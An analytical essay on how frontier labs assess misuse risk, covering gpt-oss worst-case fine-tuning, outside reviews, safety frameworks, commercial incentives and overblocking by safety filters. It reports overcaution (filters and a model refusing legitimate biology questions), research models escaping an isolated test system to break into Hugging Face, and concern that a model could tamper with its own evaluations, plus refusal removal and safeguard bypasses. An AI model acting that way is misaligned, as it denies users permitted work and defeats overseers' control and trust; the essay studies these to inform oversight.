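On 28 September 2026, OpenAI came closer to proposing an earlier review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A document written at that stage could explain why the developer did or didn't reward a dangerous skill. But OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of models that misbehave. They deal mainly with what a model might do during training, and much less with what future users might do with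 the skills it acquires.

Because the frameworks don't cover the choice of training data, a lab can comply fully with its own framework without anyone asking, before training, whether a dataset is too dangerous to use. Labs may still consider misuse when choosing data, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss, although its framework did not require this.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

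The most detailed public account of a misuse review also concerns gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained these models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away, so testing the refusals would have revealed little about the risk of release. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

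The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's part in three steps:

1. They trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it further in two dangerous subjects, biology and hacking. For biology they gave it web access and specialist material, and for hacking they used puzzles from security competitions.
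3. They compared the results with OpenAI's own o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

The comparison with o3 was meant to measure absolute danger. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and worse than o3 at hacking. In separate biology tests by SecureBio, which also created BioTIER, it performed about as well as o3.

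Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models to measure how much its release would add to what people could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, and in SecureBio's tests it beat a DeepSeek model with web access by about three to five points. But on most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the competing models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which would make gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

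The weakness of the argument from existing models is that every developer can use it. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could add up to something dangerous without reviewers objecting to any one of them. OpenAI's absolute threshold guards against this if the company sets it at the right level and doesn't move it.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. This is a documented review, the middle level of evidence, because OpenAI identified a threat, used a good deal of computing power to examine it, submitted the findings to a named body and published them. However, OpenAI ran the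 tests and set the threshold itself, and it had an obvious interest in a favourable answer because it wanted to release the model.

The review could not have influenced the pretraining data, because the researchers tested a nearly finished model. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the biology datasets had apparently made little difference.

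### Which advice OpenAI took

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before releasing gpt-oss. METR, one of those experts, later published an account of its part. It received an early draft of the study, a description of the training material and records of a trial run on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Subject of the advice | Urgent recommendations implemented | All recommendations implemented |
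|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Precautions | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Requests for other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR's table has eight, and METR considered one more partly addressed.

METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. This test mattered more than OpenAI's other three biology tests because o3 had already beaten human experts on those, and a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA might have counted as High. OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated models' scores and retested all the models. It also followed METR's advice to train gpt-oss on more material resembling ProtocolQA, which made the worst case more realistic.

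OpenAI was less forthcoming about where the High threshold lies. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which human experts a model would have to outperform. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how much higher its scores would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

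The outside review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about dangerous capabilities or further tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 working days. An earlier version of its instructions had also invited advice on precautions. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model, and nobody asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. The review also would not have covered a biotechnology company that retrained the model for legitimate research and then published the result.

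METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says that it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the published study and an earlier draft. The remaining criticisms are more credible because OpenAI reviewed them and still approved publication. However, what METR published is a poor guide to what it might have said without these restrictions, and a less independent reviewer could have agreed to more changes.

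### Changes in late 2026

OpenAI changed its procedures after an accident in July 2026, when research models in a hacking test escaped from a supposedly isolated system and broke into Hugging Face. Four months later, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

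*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document from 日本時事新聞, explains that the reviews set different requirements for a model at each stage. During research, OpenAI trains and tests a model without internet access and relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, the company tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and adds the same filters against biological and cyber misuse that it uses in public products. More tests follow before release, including outside tests of the most capable models. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage.

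This moves part of the misuse review earlier, from release to internal use. An employee could misuse a model just as a customer could, and staff often have access to stronger models. But the first of these reviews still happens when a model leaves research, after it has been trained on its data. The rules for the research stage are mainly about containing the model.

In the same period, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announces that the Astra model had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. The company had warned that this might happen, so its review was already under way while the model was in development. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models and committed the company to halting development until it had specified them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls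 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. A written procedure can therefore be well out of date for the models it governs, even when the company follows it in good faith.

An outside test of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, led to a specific change before release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported its first findings on 30 October and got updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

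SecureBio examined several versions of the model, including one with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse to help someone evade DNA suppliers' checks. The version without the filters refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

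Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request from the start, so the fix probably made little difference to ordinary customers. It protects against people who trick the filters and against misuse by approved users for whom OpenAI turns the filters off. The fix changed only how readily the model complies with requests. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, and all the versions had far more knowledge of virology than the experts SecureBio used for comparison.

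Even so, this is better evidence than a general statement that outsiders tested the model. SecureBio chose its own methods and published what it found and how and when OpenAI responded. The fix took at most about a week and is not known to have delayed the release, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a tester found a fault that only retraining could fix.

OpenAI has begun to let some outsiders look beyond the finished model. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. They will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The announced subjects do not include the choice of training data, though assessors who can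 question staff might learn why the company rejected a dataset, which they could not learn by testing a model.

Anthropic's rules require outside review only in limited circumstances. A review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not trigger the requirement by itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, and has had that power since 29 April, according to Anthropic (2026). Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust approves who is selected.

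Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes that process in the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' wishes. As at OpenAI, the newest internal checks seem to be motivated more by fear of misalignment than by fear of misuse. Misuse is still a concern, though. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

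### What practitioners say about ethics work

Researchers have interviewed the people who carry out such reviews, though mostly before the present frameworks existed. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. They found that these employees had to work within assumptions common in Silicon Valley: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people can be trusted to make good decisions, and that the market limits what a company can do. The researchers warned that ethics could become another set of procedures that left those assumptions unchallenged.

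Their account helps explain why a company might find some precautions easier to adopt than others. A filter is a technical solution that engineers can build without giving up the product. Leaving out a valuable dataset is harder to justify in the same terms, because the loss shows up in the model's test scores, while the benefit is preventing an attack that might never have happened anyway.

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Many of them were responsible for bringing ethics into product development. Their companies had adopted ethical policies, but the workers often saw little connection between those policies and what teams did. Product launches took priority. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to put into numbers. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships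 people needed to make changes.

Ali and colleagues found that workers who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups. If the same is true in AI labs, a formal review may receive less information than its designers expect. An engineer who thinks a dataset is dangerous might not say so, and the review would record no objection.

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues asked about misuse more directly in *Thorny Roses* (2023), a survey of a few dozen language technology researchers and practitioners. They concluded that the field had no clear definition of dual use. Drawing on the answers, they proposed one centred on intentional, harmful reuse, along with a checklist for researchers to complete when submitting a conference paper.

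These studies are more useful for understanding how concerns get lost than for estimating how often that happens. The samples were small, and people with strong views on ethics were probably more willing to take part. Ethics staff also deal with many issues other than misuse, including unfair treatment and privacy. The largest labs have since hired specialists in biological weapons and hacking, who may have a stronger position because they can point to thresholds their companies have published, but the interviews can't show whether they do.

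### Accounts by former employees

Former employees can describe particular decisions, which the interview studies generally can't. One of the best-known disputes was partly about training data. Timnit Gebru, who had earlier proposed datasheets for datasets, was a leader of Google's Ethical AI team when she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that developers should select and document their data carefully instead of taking whatever was on the web, and warned that people could use language models to produce extremist propaganda. In late 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

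Gebru says Google then fired her. Google said she had resigned, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, wrote that the paper fell below the company's standard for publication because it ignored relevant research. Both sides agree that Google reviewed the paper. The episode is evidence that someone at Google had raised misuse and the choice of data together, and that managers objected to how she did so. It doesn't establish how Google chose the data for its own models.

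Suchir Balaji, who helped gather internet text for GPT-4, gave a rare account of how a team thought about data while collecting it. He told The New York Times in October 2024 that the team had treated the work like a research project and so felt free to use almost anything online. He objected to copyright infringement, and OpenAI replied that fair use law protects its use of publicly available data. Balaji's account doesn't mention a decision about weapons or hacking, but if the team seldom questioned whether it was allowed to use a page, it may have spent little time on how others could misuse what the model learned from it. OpenAI later built CBRN filters for GPT-4o, which suggests that its practice became more careful.

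Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, made a broader complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman's partial admission makes the complaint more believable, but the complaint was too general to show that any review had failed.

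Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI defended the deal as a workable way to support national security and said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This reply did not address the part of her complaint about how quickly OpenAI had decided, which the company could have answered by publishing the dates and participants of its review.

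People who resign in protest are not typical employees. Those who thought a review was thorough have little reason to write about it, and someone who lost an argument may remember the other side's reasons as weaker than they were. Fear can bias the public accounts the other way, by keeping critics silent. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that employees could raise concerns through channels including an anonymous hotline.

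Both companies' frameworks now give staff a way to report violations. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Every quarter, it tells its board about reports that the company has broken the policy. If a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must inform the board promptly, but it can choose whether to inform the public.

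## Commercial pressure and the timing of misuse assessment

A developer gets most of the gain from a useful dataset, through better models and higher sales, while other people suffer most of the harm if someone misuses what the model learned. Companies tend to do too little to prevent harm to outsiders, so a developer may rush or skip a misuse review even when its managers mean well.

### The incentive in numbers

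Let *V* be what a dataset is worth to the developer, and let *H* be the expected harm from misuse, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The developer bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation. If it considers only its own finances, it leaves the data out when *sH* > *V*. Society would be better off if the developer left the data out whenever *H* > *V*. The developer therefore uses data that society would be better off without when *V* lies between *sH* and *H*.

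These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real dataset. Suppose the data is worth *V* = 20 to the developer, the expected harm from misuse is *H* = 100, and the developer bears a share *s* = 0.1 of that harm. The developer expects to bear 10 of the harm, so it trains on the data and comes out 10 ahead. Other people bear the remaining 90, and society is 80 worse off. The developer would leave the data out only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm.

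Delay further weakens a developer's incentive to prevent misuse, because companies give less weight to distant costs. A model can earn money within weeks of release, whereas serious misuse may be years away. For example, a developer might expect misuse to cause harm of 100 in five years, of which it would bear 10, while leaving the data out would cost it 20 now. If it discounts future costs by 15% a year, the 10 counts as only about 5 today (10 ÷ 1.15⁵). It would have to bear about 40% of the harm before leaving the data out made financial sense. At a discount rate of 3%, which would be more typical of a government, the full harm of 100 would still count as 86.

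The timing of the review also matters. Suppose the developer bears 30% of the harm, and repeating part of the training would cost 15. If the review comes before training, the developer leaves the data out, giving up 20 to avoid a cost of 30. After training, removing the data would cost 35, including the 15 for retraining, so the developer keeps it.

| Case | Harm the developer counts | Cost of leaving the data out | Developer's choice |
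|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears 10% | 10 | 20 | Keep |
| Same, but the harm is five years away | 5 | 20 | Keep |
| Developer bears 30%, review before training | 30 | 20 | Leave out |
| Developer bears 30%, review after training | 30 | 35 | Keep |

Society would want the data left out in all four cases. In the last two, the company judges the danger the same way but makes opposite decisions.

### Benefits and competitors

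The calculation leaves out benefits to anyone but the developer. A biology dataset might help a model find a medicine that mainly benefits patients. If such benefits came to 90 in the first example, the total benefit would be 110 and the harm 100, and society should want the developer to use the data. A lab that trains on hazardous data may therefore be doing so for profit or because it sincerely believes in the benefits.

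*H* should also include only the harm that leaving out the data would prevent. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a competitor will soon release the same knowledge, one lab's caution may delay the harm by only a few months. That weakens the case for leaving the data out, but every developer can make the same argument, as with gpt-oss.

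In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom" but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. Amodei has seen this recruitment first-hand, but he gives no figures, and his account reflects well on his own company.

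Leaving data out can also benefit a developer's business more directly. Filtering training data is harder to undo than most other safeguards, so it can help a developer justify an open-weight release, which may win users it couldn't otherwise reach. Some cautious customers may also prefer a model that contains less information about weapons. And a developer that doesn't train a skill needs fewer filters to guard against its misuse, as Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks suggests. These benefits might lead a developer to leave data out even if it bore none of the harm from misuse.

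### Lawsuits, government orders and investors

Liability raises *s* by making a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

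California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If courts accept such arguments, developers will gain less by not looking for dangers. But that case concerns what OpenAI's own agents did, and the other states' suits largely concern harm to ChatGPT's users. The allegations about violence come closest to downstream misuse. A win for the states would give developers a reason to improve safeguards and warnings, but not necessarily to change their training data.

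Liability has two further weaknesses as an incentive. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a severe pandemic could cost far more than that, so the developer would pay for a smaller share of the harm in the worst cases. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage written reviews, because a lab that records a hazard and then keeps the data in its training set has created evidence against itself.

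A government can also disrupt a lab's business, and the disruption need not be proportionate to the harm. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. Anthropic could not quickly verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit involved.

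If so, Anthropic lost almost three weeks of general sales over a bypass that gave attackers very little, and in effect bore more than the full expected harm. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) warned of a "chilling effect" on research and suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. The threat of such an order gives developers a strong reason to prevent embarrassing failures, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

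Anthropic described some of these risks when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to more safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation.

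Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. Such filings exist to inform investors, so this is weak evidence that the company is indifferent to those risks. Still, investors get a long account of the harm that could affect the company, while the public gets no comparable account of the total harm.

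### The cost of false positives

A developer that leaves hazardous knowledge in a model has to protect it with safeguards, which also block legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users. Somebody drafting sales letters might never notice the safeguards, while biologists found almost all their questions blocked.

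Independent testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 91.3% on that test, so the testers probably counted blocked questions as wrong. Customers whose blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 would have seen a much smaller drop in accuracy.

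On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the diverted tasks were as hard as the others, the safeguards lowered the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic then changed its filters several times within a few months:

| Release or update | What changed | Effect Anthropic reported |
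|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 1 July | A new filter blocks the reported bypass | Flags harmless coding requests more often |
| Opus 5, July | Users may search source code for flaws | Cyber filters expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's |
| Fable 5, 7 August | Many more health and educational questions get through | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| Fable 5.1 | Users may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session than on Fable 5 |

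The 85% figure for Opus 5 compares two models' cyber filters, while the 85% figure from August compares Fable 5's biology filters before and after an update. Anthropic forecast the Opus 5 figure from its own tests rather than counting what customers experienced.

Users complained throughout this period. The Next Web's "Access versus catastrophe" describes harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task, and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

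For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), biology researchers Constantinides and Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in patients' samples. This step makes it easier to study the DNA of microbes in the sample. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5's answer cost $2.15, and Quick graded it 75%. Two open-weight models scored 85% at their highest settings, and one of those answers cost five cents.

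This was a single question, graded only by the person who wrote it, so it can't show how often such refusals happen. It does illustrate how a developer can lose a sale without preventing anything, since the researchers got their answer elsewhere.

### Lower risk or lost sales

Anthropic loosened several of these safeguards, seemingly for different reasons. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) plausibly explains the biology change as an effort to improve accuracy. The company had deliberately started with a filter that blocked almost everything, and had promised at launch to reduce false positives. It then rewrote its rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. It also kept its limits on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development, even though drug companies could be valuable customers.

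The models themselves had not become less dangerous. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of Fable 5.1, as more capable than Mythos 5 in tests on chemical and biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 also had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. The case for loosening restrictions therefore depends on better filters.

For cybersecurity, better filters explain only part of the change. Anthropic attributes some of the 60% reduction to letting Fable 5.1 users search for software flaws. Permitting these previously forbidden requests could reduce interruptions even if the filters were no more accurate. But Anthropic also set a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1's cyber filters because the model was better at hacking.

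Commercial pressure is easiest to see in Anthropic's data retention rules. The company wanted to keep records of how customers used Fable 5 so it could detect misuse, but many businesses objected. It worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the records on the customer's own servers and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep their prompts and responses this way.

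When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it relaxed the old rule before the new system was ready, letting eligible customers use the model with no data retention until then. No new safeguard was in place to justify this, so the most likely reason is that customers wanted it. The company also had reason to know the danger, because the platform in the chikungunya case had used a similar agreement to hide its users' requests. Selecting eligible customers carefully may reduce that danger.

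Anthropic listed price, data retention and safeguards as subjects of customer feedback. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives several reasons for the company's weak third quarter, including the data retention problem, unpopular Opus models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. But Anthropic made Opus 5.5's filters more cautious in September, so it did not loosen its safeguards every time customers complained.

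Complaints also led Anthropic to change a safeguard soon after Fable 5's launch. Users had objected to hidden limits on the model's help with developing advanced language models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and the company made the limits visible but kept them in place. It warned that users might see more false positives.

The biology update looks mainly like an improvement in accuracy, the data retention change mainly like a response to customers, and the cyber changes like both. To be more certain, outsiders would need to know how often the filters missed dangerous requests before and after each update. Anthropic reported the fall in interruptions, but for biology it said only that it had checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

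### Assessment under time pressure

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains the clearest admission of haste. Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own tests, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic was concerned that a misaligned model could tamper with the tests, though it thought this unlikely here. It also warned that staff on compressed schedules might accept code changes they don't fully understand. An error introduced this way could just as easily spoil a test for weapons knowledge.

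Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's cyber tests and had reached the limit of what those tests could measure, so the company could no longer use them to track progress. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but said this conclusion was less clear than it would like. It released the model anyway and said it was investing in harder tests.

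These admissions are credible because they embarrass the company, but they don't establish that more time would have changed the decision. Anthropic had tested many versions during training, used the highest scores any of them achieved, and consulted outside experts. The admissions are better evidence that the schedule reduced certainty than that it hid a known danger.

Speed affected Anthropic's choice of safeguard for Fable 5. The company said it tuned the filters broadly to release the model "both safely and quickly". It estimated that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

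Anthropic took misuse seriously when it blocked almost all biology, and it gave up some sales by doing so. Blocking biology also let it start earning money from every other subject immediately, while biologists bore much of the burden of the early release. The company argues that a delay would have denied everyone the model's benefits to spare one group some frustration. That is a reasonable defence of the filters, but it doesn't justify the choice of training data.

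### Pause promises and a six-week delay

A promise to stop can protect a review from time pressure, provided the company keeps it even when stopping hurts its business. Anthropic weakened its own promise in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

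Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because of its benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. If one company pauses while its competitors continue, the pause also prevents little harm. But a promise that depends on what competitors do is weakest when they are moving fast, which is also when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice and show the company's priorities most clearly.

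Nine months later, Anthropic did delay its work without waiting for competitors. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement on 30 November, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

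In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that the company waits. This estimate is a poor measure of Anthropic's sincerity, because a delay can be expensive for one company and still make little difference to the world.

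Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing a month before the delay that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is evidence against that conclusion, but it supports his other one, that the company was understating to investors how much it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in a later commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

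For misuse, the reasons for the delay matter more than its length. Better security helps limit misuse, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters. The delay came early enough for Anthropic to review the pretraining data, but the company did not give this as a reason. Its separate pause on releasing new models is more closely related to misuse.

### Telling profit from honest judgement

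A lab that cares only about profit and one that sincerely weighs the public benefit will often make the same choice. For example, both will train on ordinary programming data, because customers want models that can code and such models do a great deal of good. An outsider can tell the two labs apart only when the most profitable choice differs from the one that best serves the public.

One such case is a dataset with large public benefits and little commercial value, such as research on a disease that mainly affects poor countries. A lab that defends its use of hazardous biology by citing medical benefits should also be willing to fund such work. Another case is a profitable capability that mostly benefits a few customers but exposes everyone to the risk. A lab deserves suspicion if it always finds the benefits greater when the revenue is greater.

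Written criteria would help if the lab set them before it knew the commercial result. Before loosening a filter, it could record how many missed dangerous requests it would accept and what evidence would make it tighten the filter again. For training data, it could record the expected benefit, who would receive it, and how much harm it would accept. An auditor could later compare these records with what happened. The comparison would mean more if the people who wrote the records did not have bonuses that depended on the release.

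Anthropic's share sale may provide further evidence. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. A listed company must publish quarterly results, so outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic loosens its safeguards after weak sales. If it did so repeatedly, and the safeguards caught no more dangerous requests than before, commercial pressure would be the most likely explanation.
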